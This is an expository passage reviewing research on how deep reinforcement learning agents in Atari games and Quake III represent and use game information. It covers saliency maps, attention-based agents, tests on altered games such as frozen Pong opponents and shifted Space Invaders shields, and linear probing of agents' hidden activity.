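In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) looked at how researchers use saliency maps as evidence. They reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about game agents in 11 of them. Forty of the claims included an explanation of the agent's behavior, but only three came with more direct experimental evidence. Eight of the 46, including the ones about aiming, were from Greydanus and colleagues, and none of the eight came with such evidence.

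One of the three tested claims was about Space Invaders, where Annasamy and Sycara had noticed that their agent tended to shoot from the far left, which cleared a triangular formation of invaders. When they inverted the triangle, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear it. This was a different agent from the one that seemed to aim, but its success in the normal game evidently depended on a habit that suited one formation.

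Atrey and colleagues object to blurring because it changes the image but not the game state. It produces screens that the game could never display, and an agent's response to them may reveal little about how it normally plays. They preferred to change the game state and have the game draw the new screen. They did this with Toybox, a set of rewritten versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders that Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) introduced in *ToyBox*. A researcher can pause a Toybox game, move its objects, and let the agent continue playing.

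Atrey and colleagues first tested tunneling in Breakout, the best-known example of a strategy in an Atari agent. Greydanus and colleagues had reported that their agent entered a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, after which the tunnel stayed salient until the agent had finished it. If an agent recognizes tunnels and aims at them, the bright spot on the saliency map should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall of bricks, mirrored the whole scene including ball and paddle, and shifted the bricks sideways. The bright spot did not carry over to the mirrored tunnel, and it grew weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. The saliency therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

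This is unsurprising given the network's design. The layer after the convolutional ones has separate weights for each screen position, so what the network learns about a tunnel on the left doesn't necessarily carry over to one on the right.

Foley and colleagues had already tested tunneling directly. For every brick on the board, they cleared the rest of its column, leaving a nearly finished tunnel, and timed how long a trained agent took to hit the remaining brick. The median times ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on the brick. An agent with 10 million steps of training favored the right side of the screen, and one with 50 million favored the center column, regardless of which bricks remained. An agent that keeps sending the ball to one place will eventually dig a tunnel there and collect the points without having planned to. This is a serious alternative to the "far-sighted" reading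 of the Breakout tunnel, although Foley and colleagues did not test the agents that first made the tunnel famous.

The other tests used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player must cover a maze while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and left the rest of the game alone. For each change, they compared how far reward and saliency departed from the original run.

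| Change to the displayed score | Correlation between change in reward and change in object saliency |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Set to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Counted down from 3,000 | 0.119 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 |

Even at the highest of these correlations, one quantity accounts for only about 7.5 percent of the variation in the other. The agent lost different amounts of reward under the four changes, usually by dying early, while the saliency of the score stayed much the same. Object saliency is a variant that hides whole objects instead of blurring patches, and it finds the objects by matching them against templates (*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

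Atrey and colleagues took this as evidence against relying on saliency maps, but it also supports a more favorable view of them. The displayed score does not affect what happens in Amidar, yet changing it hurt the agent's play. The maps correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, a shortcut few people would have guessed. They did not show how the agent used the score or which changes to it would hurt its play most.

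Enemies also looked more salient when they were close to the player, but measurements of object saliency over 1,000 frames did not confirm this. The blurring method showed a weak tendency in that direction during normal play, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, so distance probably wasn't the cause.

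The agent may not have needed to watch the enemies, because in Amidar they follow fixed loops. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) changed how the enemies moved, started them close to the player, and removed the button for jumping over them. The agent then died quickly. The researchers concluded that agents may have memorized the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid them.

Tosch and colleagues also tested Space Invaders. Greydanus and colleagues had suggested that their agent monitored the area above the cannon to see whether a shield protected it. In the Toybox version, removing two of the three shields did not noticeably change where the agent tended to stand. This is weak evidence because even random play scored fairly well in that version, so the agent may have gained little from learning about shields.

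### Agents with built-in attention

A more direct approach is to build an agent that has to select what it looks at. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, did this for 57 Atari games. Their network turns the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 cells, each with a key, which describes the cell, and a content vector C. A memory layer sends out four queries at each step. For a query q, the attention on cell i is

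Aᵢ = exp(q · Kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · Kⱼ)

where K is the key, and the answer that comes back is the weighted sum Σ AᵢCᵢ. The weights add up to 1, and the part of the network that chooses actions gets its information about the screen only through these answers. A cell with a weight near zero therefore contributes almost nothing, whereas a dark area in a blur map may just mean that the blur was too mild. Mott and colleagues checked this by setting every weight below a tenth of the maximum to zero in four games, including Space Invaders, and found that the agent played about as well as before.

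In Ms. Pac-Man and in Alien, another maze game, the agent's attention ran along the corridors ahead of the player and followed the layout of the maze. When a ghost was in the way, the agent took another path. Mott and colleagues called this forward planning. This behavior suggests planning more strongly than the tracking of a single invader does, because the attention covered places the player had not yet reached. But the agent could check a corridor for ghosts using only their present positions, without predicting how they would move.

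In Space Invaders, the agent kept a spot of attention on each side of the cannon. If a bullet crossed one of these "trip-wires", the agent moved the other way. Mott and colleagues suggested that it had learned how much time it needed to react and placed its attention far enough out to allow for it. That would be a useful adaptation to the speed of bullets, but the described behavior is a reaction to a bullet crossing a point at a fixed distance, much like the rules that guide some insects to their prey. Atrey and colleagues list both the trip-wires and the corridor scanning among the untested claims.

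Mott and colleagues tested whether attention affected action in Seaquest by pasting a picture of a fish into the frames at an unexpected time and place. The agent attended to the fish, moved toward it and fired. The fish was only a picture, so the shot did nothing, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is good evidence that the agent responds to enemies in positions where it has not met them before, and had not simply memorized when to shoot. The experiment doesn't test whether the agent expected the fish to move.

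These maps are also harder to interpret because the layers that fill the grid have their own memory and mix neighboring cells at every step. A cell may therefore contain information about where something was a moment ago or how fast it is moving. Attention shows which cell the agent drew on, but not what information it used from that cell.

In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) compared their agents' attention with recordings of where human players looked, and found a much closer match than chance. This is some evidence that the agents use relevant parts of the screen, but a person and a network can look at the same object and use the information quite differently.

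### Maps that match behavior

More recent work has tied saliency to behavior more systematically. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on four Atari games and added up the saliency on each kind of object. In Breakout, agents trained with the Deep Q-Network algorithm or a close relative ended up with about 60 percent of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20 percent for agents trained with A2C or PPO.

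The researchers then changed the color of the bricks. The first two kinds of agent failed almost completely, while the other two played about as well as before. Changing the color of the wall or the score display, which had little saliency, had little effect on any of them. Here the maps correctly indicated failures that could not have been predicted from the agents' scores.

Experience replay seems to be part of the cause. When the Deep Q-Network had a small store of past steps, its saliency on the bricks was closer to that of the other agents, and it coped better with the new colors. Saliency also matched agents' behavior in a version of Pong with two balls, where they usually went for the ball with the higher saliency. This held even when the researchers trained new agents with the balls' colors swapped.

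These results are stronger than the early ones because the researchers compared many agents and then checked their behavior. The maps still depend on the method used to make them. In the two-ball Pong, maps made by blurring or from gradients put more than 60 percent of the saliency on the background, probably in part because a blurred patch is much wider than a ball. Beylier and colleagues also acknowledge that assigning saliency to objects may obscure relations such as distances and velocities, which an agent would need to fire ahead of a moving target.

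Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that the underlying difficulty is the lack of a known right answer. They note that the hint-pixel test worked only because Greydanus and colleagues had planted the answer themselves. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console so that gradient-based methods can trace a pixel back to the console's memory and program. Their version reproduces the memory and screen exactly in all 64 games they tried. Because the console's workings are fully known, researchers can use it to test which saliency methods identify real causes. So far Maier and colleagues have shown that such tests are feasible, but a method that succeeds on a console could still fail on a trained network.

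Saliency maps are most useful for finding cues that an agent may depend on, including unexpected ones such as the score in Amidar. They don't show what the network computes from those cues. For example, blurring an invader degrades the information about both its position and its speed, so it can't replace a test that changes only the speed.

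## Altered Atari games: whether skill survives small changes

If an agent returns the ball because it represents how the ball moves, it should keep returning it after a change that doesn't affect the ball. Several groups have tested this by altering a game slightly and having a trained agent play it without further training. Researchers mainly disagree about whether a low score in the altered game comes from trouble recognizing objects, a wrong model of how they move, or a routine that only worked in the original game.

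### Early tests in Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained A3C agents on standard Breakout and then changed the layout without changing how the ball moved or what earned points. When they moved the paddle up a few pixels, the agents averaged 0.6 points a game. When they instead put a wall in the middle of the screen, the agents averaged 9.6.

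They compared these agents with their own model-based agent, the Schema Network, which learns small cause-and-effect rules. Each rule lists the conditions under which an object will move to a certain place or a reward will arrive. The network chooses actions by searching backward from a possible reward for a sequence of events that would lead to it. After training only on a smaller version of Breakout, it averaged 36.3 points in the standard game, 41.4 with the raised paddle and 35.2 with the wall.

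This is good evidence that a learned predictive model can carry over to a new layout, but weaker evidence about A3C. Kansky and colleagues did not report how well their A3C agents played standard Breakout, so we can't tell how much performance they lost. They trained those agents for only 200,000 frames, while Greydanus and colleagues trained theirs for 40 million. The Schema Network also received a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. When A3C received this list as well as the image, its score with the raised paddle rose to 11.1.

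In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained an improved Deep Q-Network on a rewritten version of the maze game Amidar. In their main example, they filled in one segment of the maze before the game began. This left the agent with slightly less to cover, yet its reward fell by about a factor of ten. The agent did worst when they filled in up to four segments or started the player in a new place. It then mostly stood still and often lost without covering a single segment. Agents trained directly on these versions earned 77 and 90 percent of the baseline reward, so the changes had not made the game too hard to learn.

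The network's value estimates failed along with its play. In the normal game, the errors were small, and the estimates were about as often too high as too low. In the altered games, the estimates were consistently too high, so the network kept predicting rewards that the agent never collected.

An experimenter who designs an alteration may, even unintentionally, choose one that the agent handles badly. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, avoided this by using the original Atari games' alternative modes, which the designers had added to entertain people. They trained Deep Q-Networks on the default modes of four games for 50 million frames and tested them on other modes. The table gives their results for Space Invaders. Its last column appears to be the score from repeating whichever single action works best.

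| Mode of Space Invaders | Trained on default mode | Trained on this mode | One action repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 698.8 | 698.8 | 243.6 |
| Shields slide from side to side | 258.9 | 753.6 | 192.6 |
| Sliding shields, wider cannon | 140.4 | 698.5 | 180.9 |
| Invaders hidden until a shot hits | 179.0 | 518.0 | 174.6 |

In the default mode, the agent scored 455 points more than repeating a single action did. With sliding shields the margin was 66, although the invaders and the shots moved as before. An agent that used those movements to work out how far ahead to aim would still have aimed correctly, and would only have had to wait for a gap in the shields. The test with hidden invaders is less informative, because an agent that sees only the last four frames can't locate invaders that appear in none of them.

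Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, provides a cleaner comparison because one of its modes has the same objects as the default, but some cars speed up and slow down. The agent trained on the default mode saw its score fall from 31.4 to 15.8 in this mode, while an agent trained on this mode scored 29.9. An agent that judged each gap from the current speed of the cars should have lost much less.

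### Pong without the helpful opponent

In Pong, researchers know that the agents used the height of the opponent's paddle as a cue, and they could remove that cue while changing little else. The built-in opponent moves its paddle up or down toward the ball's height, so the paddle's height is a good estimate of the ball's.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) revealed the shortcut using agents called SCoBots, which turn the screen into named quantities, such as positions and distances, and then choose actions by rules that a person can read as a decision tree. The tree for Pong relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles, possibly because the ball flickers on the screen and the opponent's paddle is a more dependable cue. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the scores of both SCoBots and ordinary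 deep networks collapsed.

A missing paddle makes the picture unfamiliar, so this test alone leaves some doubt. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of altered Atari games, including one that keeps the paddle on the screen and breaks only the link between its movement and the ball's. Because the games' source code is not public, HackAtari alters them by overwriting the console's memory during play. Two memory cells hold the height of the opponent's paddle, but only overwriting cell 21 moves it, because the game restores cell 50 at the next step. While the ball is traveling toward the agent, HackAtari holds the opponent's paddle at the height where it last hit the ball. The paddle moves normally again once the agent returns the ball.

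In the version of Pong with the frozen opponent, the ball bounces as it does in the normal game, and every object looks the same. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on the normal game with PPO, a common model-free method. These agents averaged 16.0 in the normal game and −12.6 against the frozen opponent. Random play scored −20.1. Agents trained on the altered game reached 18.1, so that version was no harder to learn.

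In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with six kinds of agent. They included M-DQN, i-DQN and C51, which are later variants of the Deep Q-Network (DQN), and IMPALA, an actor-critic method with a more complex network.

| Agent | Normal Pong | Opponent frozen |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
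| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Four of these agents had played normal Pong almost perfectly while relying on something other than the ball's own position. This directly refutes the inference that an agent with a high score must be using an accurate model to guide its play. Their networks may still have held information about the ball that barely affected their actions.

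Agents do not always learn the shortcut. IMPALA was a weaker player in the normal game, but its score fell by only three points when the opponent was frozen, so it presumably followed the ball. Two PPO agents that received masks marking the objects on the screen instead of the full picture still scored 12 against the frozen opponent, down from 18 and 19 in the normal game.

### Easier games, lower scores

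A person might also do worse at an unfamiliar mode if it is harder, so Blüml and colleagues concentrated on alterations meant to make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. For example, they stopped the cars in Freeway and removed the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs toward her joey. By then HackAtari had more than 224 variations of over 33 games. The tests covered 32 variations of 17 games, according to the paper's full list, though the paper gives the number of variations as 30 in one place.

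Most of the agents had trained for 200 million frames on the normal games, and each played 30 episodes of every version. To compare games with different scoring, the researchers subtracted the score of random play:

change = [(A′ − R′) − (A − R)] / |A − R|

where A and R are the scores of the agent and of random play in the normal game, and A′ and R′ are their scores in the altered one. A value of 0 means no change, and −1 means that the agent has fallen to the level of random play. For the DQN agent in Pong, where random play scored −20.6 in both versions, the change is (5.6 − 39.6) / 39.6, or −0.86. For IMPALA it is about −0.10.

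Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to check that the alterations made the games no harder for humans. Each participant practiced one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the normal version for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. The researchers analyzed data from 128 of the 160 people who finished, excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical problems, though one passage of the paper gives the number analyzed as 134. Scores rose from the normal to the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the alteration added police cars, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze.

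On the same 15 variations, IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10, and the other pixel-based agents did worse overall. Nine of those losses are visible in the raw scores. The tenth seems to be Bowling, where IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62, but random play scored 90.

The contrast with people is real, but other factors may explain part of it. Participants all played the altered version last, so practice may explain some of their improvement. Many were also close to beginners and had little skill to lose. In Pong their score went from −15.2 to −12.2, and in Boxing they scored below random play in both versions. They also had instructions. The sample page for Freeway explained the goal and the scoring, and mentioned that all the cars had stopped.

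A game that is easier for a person is not always easier for an agent that learns from the score. In Kangaroo without monkeys, every pixel-based agent scored close to zero, but so did PPO agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained on that version from the start, for 10 million frames, which scored zero. Punching monkeys earns points early, while the joey is a long climb away, and an agent that begins with random moves may never get there. Seaquest without enemies has a similar problem, because the agents had earned their points by shooting them. A low score in these games shows that the agent had not learned another way to earn points, but it is very weak evidence of how accurately the agent represented the game.

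### Moving the shields in Space Invaders

The Space Invaders results in the paper's appendix are more useful here because the alteration removes no source of points. Blüml and colleagues moved the shields one or three pixels to the right, a change people often fail to notice.

| Player | Normal | Shields moved 1 pixel | Shields moved 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,173 | 1,314 | 475 |
| M-DQN | 6,183 | 2,863 | 820 |
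| i-DQN | 3,225 | 3,853 | 1,037 |
| PPO | 1,406 | 1,533 | 1,158 |
| IMPALA | 11,514 | 10,415 | 8,252 |
| People | 238 | not tested | 287 |
| Random play | 138 | 118 | 126 |

The scores vary widely from game to game, and for PPO and IMPALA the uncertainty ranges before and after the three-pixel shift overlap or nearly overlap. DQN, the kind of agent Hassabis showed in the lecture, lost about nine-tenths of its advantage over random play after the shift, which is far too large a drop to be chance.

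Moving the shields doesn't change how far ahead of an invader the agent has to aim. If the agent had relied on a general model of how invaders and shots move, it should have played nearly as well after the shift. We can't tell from the score whether it aimed badly, dodged badly, or shot into its own shields. In normal games the shields always start in the same place, so a network could use their edges as fixed marks for where to stand and when to fire. That shortcut would be much like relying on the opponent's paddle in Pong.

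The cause might also be in how the network processes images. On the shrunken screen that the network receives, the shields' three-pixel shift becomes about 1.6 pixels, while the first layer applies its filters only at every fourth pixel. Such a small shift changes the values in that layer rather than just moving them, so every later layer receives a pattern that rarely occurred in training. To choose between these explanations, an experimenter would have to record where the agent's shots went, separately for each invader's height and speed.

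Removing the shields altogether is a bigger change, but it did less damage to a different agent. In tests by Delfosse and colleagues, the score of PPO agents fell from 724 points to 496 when the shields were removed, while agents trained without shields reached 1,181. Together with the PPO and IMPALA rows of the table, this suggests that heavy dependence on the shields is a property of particular agents, not of learning from pixels in general.

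### What a lower score can mean

In all these experiments, the agent's vision might be failing while its model of the game remains accurate. Agents that receive object masks help test this, because a mask shows where objects are regardless of their color. The table gives scores before and after each change for three PPO-trained agents that Blüml and colleagues compared.

| Change | Full picture | Object masks | Binary masks |
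|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player turned red | 99 → −1 | 94 → 80 | 96 → 96 |
| River Raid: new colors | 16,186 → 368 | 7,948 → 7,638 | 7,958 → 7,850 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 278 → 11 | 290 → 4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 7,225 → 357 | 5,195 → 281 | 4,227 → 548 |

The reply is right about changes of color. These changes hardly affected the agents with masks, so the pixel-based agent's collapse is evidence about its vision, not about its knowledge of how boxers or boats move. The reply doesn't work for the still ice floes or the new maze, where agents that could easily locate the objects failed just as badly. SCoBots, which choose actions from explicit positions and distances, did better, losing less than 30 percent in 9 of the 15 games.

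The change to Frostbite arguably goes beyond appearance, because the floes the player jumps between always moved in training. An agent that allowed for their movement was predicting correctly for the original game. On the scale that Mitchell describes, it may have had an orrery, which gives the right positions as long as nothing about the system changes. This is a fair defense of a narrow model, but a model that took each floe's speed from the screen would have handled a speed of zero without difficulty, so the agent probably treated the usual motion as a constant. The defense doesn't apply to Pong, because the ball the agent had to intercept moved exactly as in training.

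IMPALA's results are some evidence that such agents learn more than shortcuts. On a scale where random play is 0 and a professional games tester is 1, its average over the altered games stayed above 1. That average excludes the lowest and highest quarters of the results, so it can stay high despite complete failures, such as IMPALA's scores of zero in Kangaroo and Frostbite. In Boxing, it scored its usual 94 when the two fighters swapped places, but −3 when its own fighter was changed to red. It seems to have learned something general about where to stand and when to punch, but in a way that depends on a particular color.

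Why IMPALA did better is unclear. Blüml and colleagues credit its network in one passage and its training method in another. The paper also describes the PPO agents' network in two incompatible ways, so comparing IMPALA with PPO can't show which explanation is right.

Changing how agents are trained helps to some extent. Witty and colleagues began each training game with 50 random actions, which exposed the agent to more of the maze, and its reward in the altered games almost doubled. Farebrother and colleagues used regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. This raised the score with sliding shields from 258.9 to 456.0, though the results differed greatly between runs.

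Farebrother and colleagues also took the agent that had scored 258.9 with sliding shields and trained it on that mode. After 10 million frames it scored 617.8, while a new network with the same amount of training on that mode scored 203.6. The old network had evidently already learned much that applied to the altered game, despite its low initial score.

A further experiment suggests that the agents' reusable knowledge was mostly about recognizing objects and their immediate surroundings. The researchers took agents trained with regularization and reset some of their layers before retraining. After 10 million frames, the score was 701.8 with the whole network kept and 669.3 with only the three convolutional layers kept. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from layers too local to compare a distant invader's position with the cannon's. This doesn't prove that the reusable knowledge was mostly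 local, because the later layers might relearn a simple aiming formula within 10 million frames, and in Freeway the convolutional layers alone helped much less.

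## Atari, Quake III and Crafter: what agents trained only on reward encode

An agent that fails in an altered game may still have accurate information about it. The Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle could have encoded the ball's position but made little use of it. Researchers could test this by probing the agents' activity, but not from their scores alone.

### How to probe a game agent

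To test whether a Breakout agent encodes the ball's column, an experimenter can take the true column from the console's memory and the activity from one hidden layer, say 256 numbers per frame. A linear probe then estimates the column as

ŷ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₅₆z₂₅₆ + b

The experimenter fits the weights w and the constant b on some of the games and measures the errors on the others. The agent's weights stay fixed. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a brick is still there, logistic regression turns the same kind of sum into a probability.

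The test frames should come from separate games because neighboring frames are nearly identical. If the probe trains on frame 1,000 and the test includes frame 1,001, it can do well by memorizing screens.

The usual argument for a linear probe is that the network's next layer also begins by computing weighted sums, so it could use any information the probe can read. A more powerful probe may find more information, but it may compute some of it itself instead of reading it from the network.

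### What to compare a probe with

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The simplest comparison is with a guess that ignores the network. If the player has three lives in 80 percent of the frames, always answering "three" is right 80 percent of the time.

A probe of the raw input tests whether the fact was easy to read before the network processed it, the condition Li and colleagues call "learned". In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026), a probe of raw pixels located the ball less accurately than a constant guess, while probes of two learned simulators located it well. But this comparison somewhat favors the network. Four frames of 84 by 84 pixels contain 28,224 numbers, so a probe of the pixels has far more weights to fit than a probe of a hidden layer. With limited data, it may fail even when a suitable weighted sum exists.

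Comparing the trained network with an untrained one helps with this problem. The untrained network has the same design but random weights, which scramble the image without destroying its information, so a probe can often recover much of it. Only a higher score on the trained network is evidence that training made the fact easier to read.

The experimenter can also shuffle the labels, pairing each frame's activity with the ball's column from some other frame. A probe trained on these pairs shows what score to expect when the activity is unrelated to the labels. A stricter version accounts for time. For example, the number of invaders falls as a game of Space Invaders goes on, so a probe could estimate it from any activity that tracks elapsed time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem in language models by shuffling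 labels only among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. The equivalent in a game would be to swap labels between frames from the same moment of different games. A probe that relied on elapsed time would do just as well after the swap.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize, which shuffling does not show. They trained probes on a language model to name each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. The language model can't have learned these random labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

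| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real task, but the 1,000-unit probe could have reached its score largely by memorizing. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the model's first layer than on its second, 97.2 versus 96.6, but selectivity was higher on the second.

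*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this method. It argues that the control task is unlike language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but gets only one random label, and that the ideal solution to the task is pure memorization. It's also unclear how to apply the method to games, where the same screen rarely recurs and there is no vocabulary to label at random. For games, comparing with an untrained network and testing on frames from separate games are probably more useful safeguards.

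A probe that passes all these checks still doesn't show that the agent uses the fact. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained networks on examples that all had the same value of some property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the networks' activity.

### Reading the memory of 22 Atari games

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, made such studies practical for Atari. They used annotated copies of the games' code to find what each relevant byte of the console's memory stores, and labeled 308 variables across 22 games, including seven variables in Space Invaders. Most are positions, scores, lives or the presence of particular objects. Decoding these variables from an agent's network would be evidence that it represents the game's state, but not that it has a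 predictive model.

A byte can take 256 values, so each probe chose among 256 answers. The researchers removed duplicates and variables that hardly varied, then trained each probe on 35,000 frames and scored it on 10,000 others. The score, F1, is 1 for a perfect probe and combines how often the probe is right when it gives a certain answer with the share of frames with that answer that it finds.

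They mainly compared ways of training a network without reward, but an appendix also covers agents trained on reward with PPO for 50 million frames. All the results below use frames from a PPO agent's play.

| Network probed | All 22 games | Space Invaders | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common value) | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Untrained | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Trained on reward | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
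| Trained to predict the next frame | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Trained to recognize which frame comes next | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the labels themselves | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.87 |

The reward-trained network did worse than the untrained one in 20 of the 22 games. It tied in Asteroids and did better only in Tennis, with 0.66 against 0.25. In a few games the agent had nothing to learn from. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the PPO agent that supplied the frames scored zero, and the probe of the reward-trained network did no better than guessing. But that doesn't explain the poor result in Pong, where the agent that supplied the frames won by the maximum 21 points. The researchers probably probed the same agent. If so, its network supported nearly perfect play even though a linear probe could recover hardly any exact positions from it.

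This result counts against the idea that skill at a game requires an accurate and easily readable record of everything on the screen. It's weaker evidence that the agents lacked the facts they needed. The score treats an error of one pixel like an error of a hundred, although a rough position may be enough to play well. The agent may also encode relations between objects instead of their positions. To return a ball in Breakout, it's enough to know

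d = ball's column − paddle's column

If the two columns varied independently and by the same amount, d would account for only half the variation in the ball's column. A skilled player keeps d close to zero, so d contains almost no information about where the ball is on the screen. A probe for the ball's column would therefore fail, most badly on the best players. A probe for d would succeed, but Anand and colleagues labeled the variables that the games store in memory, not the differences between them.

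The networks might also encode the facts in a form that a linear probe can't read, or in an earlier layer. Anand and colleagues call the result preliminary and say it needs thorough investigation with other agents. Their listed settings don't include frame stacking, so their networks had little information about motion.

Still, the network trained to predict the next frame scored 0.67 on the probes in Pong, compared with 0.09 for the agent trained on reward. The two had the same basic design and were tested with the same probes on the same frames, so the difference is hard to dismiss. Maximizing the game score evidently doesn't reward a network for keeping track of the whole screen the way predicting frames does, at least not in a form that is easy to read.

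Other kinds of training can also produce an unbalanced record of the game. In Boxing, where the screen includes a clock, one method that trains a network to match present frames with later ones gave a probe score of 0.79 for the clock but only 0.04 for each boxer's vertical position. The clock alone was enough to tell frames apart, so the network could match them without encoding the boxers. An average over all the variables would partly hide this gap.

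A network can encode many facts about a game without encoding the ones that matter most for scoring, so high probe scores do not guarantee that it is a good basis for play. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared the probe scores of networks trained in various ways without reward with how well agents built on them played. On four Atari games, the correlation was 0.53 for probes of the console's memory, which could be due to chance, and 0.78 for probes that predicted reward.

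### The direction of the ball

An agent needs information about motion to fire ahead of an invader or move a paddle into place early. Suau, He and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this information in an agent that had learned Breakout from reward. To make the game harder, they gave each frame a 50% chance of being replaced with a black one. Their agent received one frame at a time. It had a memory layer and a second path that let information useful only at that moment bypass the memory. It averaged 83 points, compared with 21 for an agent with an ordinary memory layer and 27 for one that received the last eight frames together.

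The researchers then looked for the weighted sums of the agent's activity that correlated best with the ball's velocity and with the number of bricks destroyed. When they plotted the memory's activity this way, it formed four clusters, one for each diagonal direction of the ball. Activity in the path that bypassed the memory tracked the number of bricks destroyed.

The agent must have worked out the ball's direction from earlier frames and kept it in memory, so the finding is some of the best evidence that reward alone can teach an Atari agent to represent motion. A comparison with an untrained memory of the same design would show how much of the clustering came from training. To predict where a ball will land, an agent would also need to know the ball's position, its speed and any walls in its path.

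Suau and colleagues found a similar result in a simulated road junction, where an agent controlled the traffic lights but observed only the cars close to the junction. Cars could leave its view and return 32 steps later. The researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct the whole road from the agent's internal activity, including the parts the agent could not observe, and it did so fairly well. The agent's memory therefore contained information about cars that had left its view, but not necessarily their current positions, because the decoder could work those out from when each car left.

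None of these studies tested whether a reward-trained Atari agent encodes an enemy's future position, which is what the Space Invaders claim is about.

### Two hundred questions about capture the flag

In the largest probe study of a pixel-based agent, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play capture the flag in a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. A player hit by an opponent drops any flag they are carrying, leaving it "stray", and returns to base. The agents saw only a player's first-person view, shrunk to 84 by 84 color pixels. Each game took place on a randomly generated map, so the agents could not memorize the layout.

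The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and applied each to five moments from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which made 200 facts to decode. For each fact, they trained a linear probe on 4.5 million game situations and tested it on separate games. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random "yes" situation than to a random "no" situation (50 percent for guessing).

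The probes found a wide variety of information, and facts about the recent past were especially easy to decode. The probe for whether both flags were stray scored 91 percent, compared with 70 percent for an agent trained more simply, by playing against copies of itself. The researchers also probed an untrained copy of the network and the agent at several stages of training. Facts about the agent's own base became decodable first, then facts about the opponent's base and about picking up the flag, and later facts about its teammate's situation.

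Some single units tracked one fact about the game almost perfectly. One was active when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. The information about the teammate was spread across many units after 45,000 training games and concentrated in this one after about 200,000. A unit counted as selective if a single threshold on its activity showed correctly whether the fact was true more than 97 percent of the time, across 100 games of 4,500 steps each.

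Several of these facts concern things that may be outside the agent's line of sight, such as a teammate carrying the flag on the other side of the map, but the game shows the flags' status on screen. Saliency maps showed that the agent's value estimate was sensitive to that display, so the unit that tracks the teammate could be responding to it too. That would still be a good way to represent the game state, but it would require no memory or inference. Facts about the past, such as whether the agent had recently seen its teammate, are better evidence of memory. The agent also had a separate memory store, and after exploring a new indoor map it mostly recalled what it had stored at the entrances to the two bases, which would make sense if it was using those memories to find its way.

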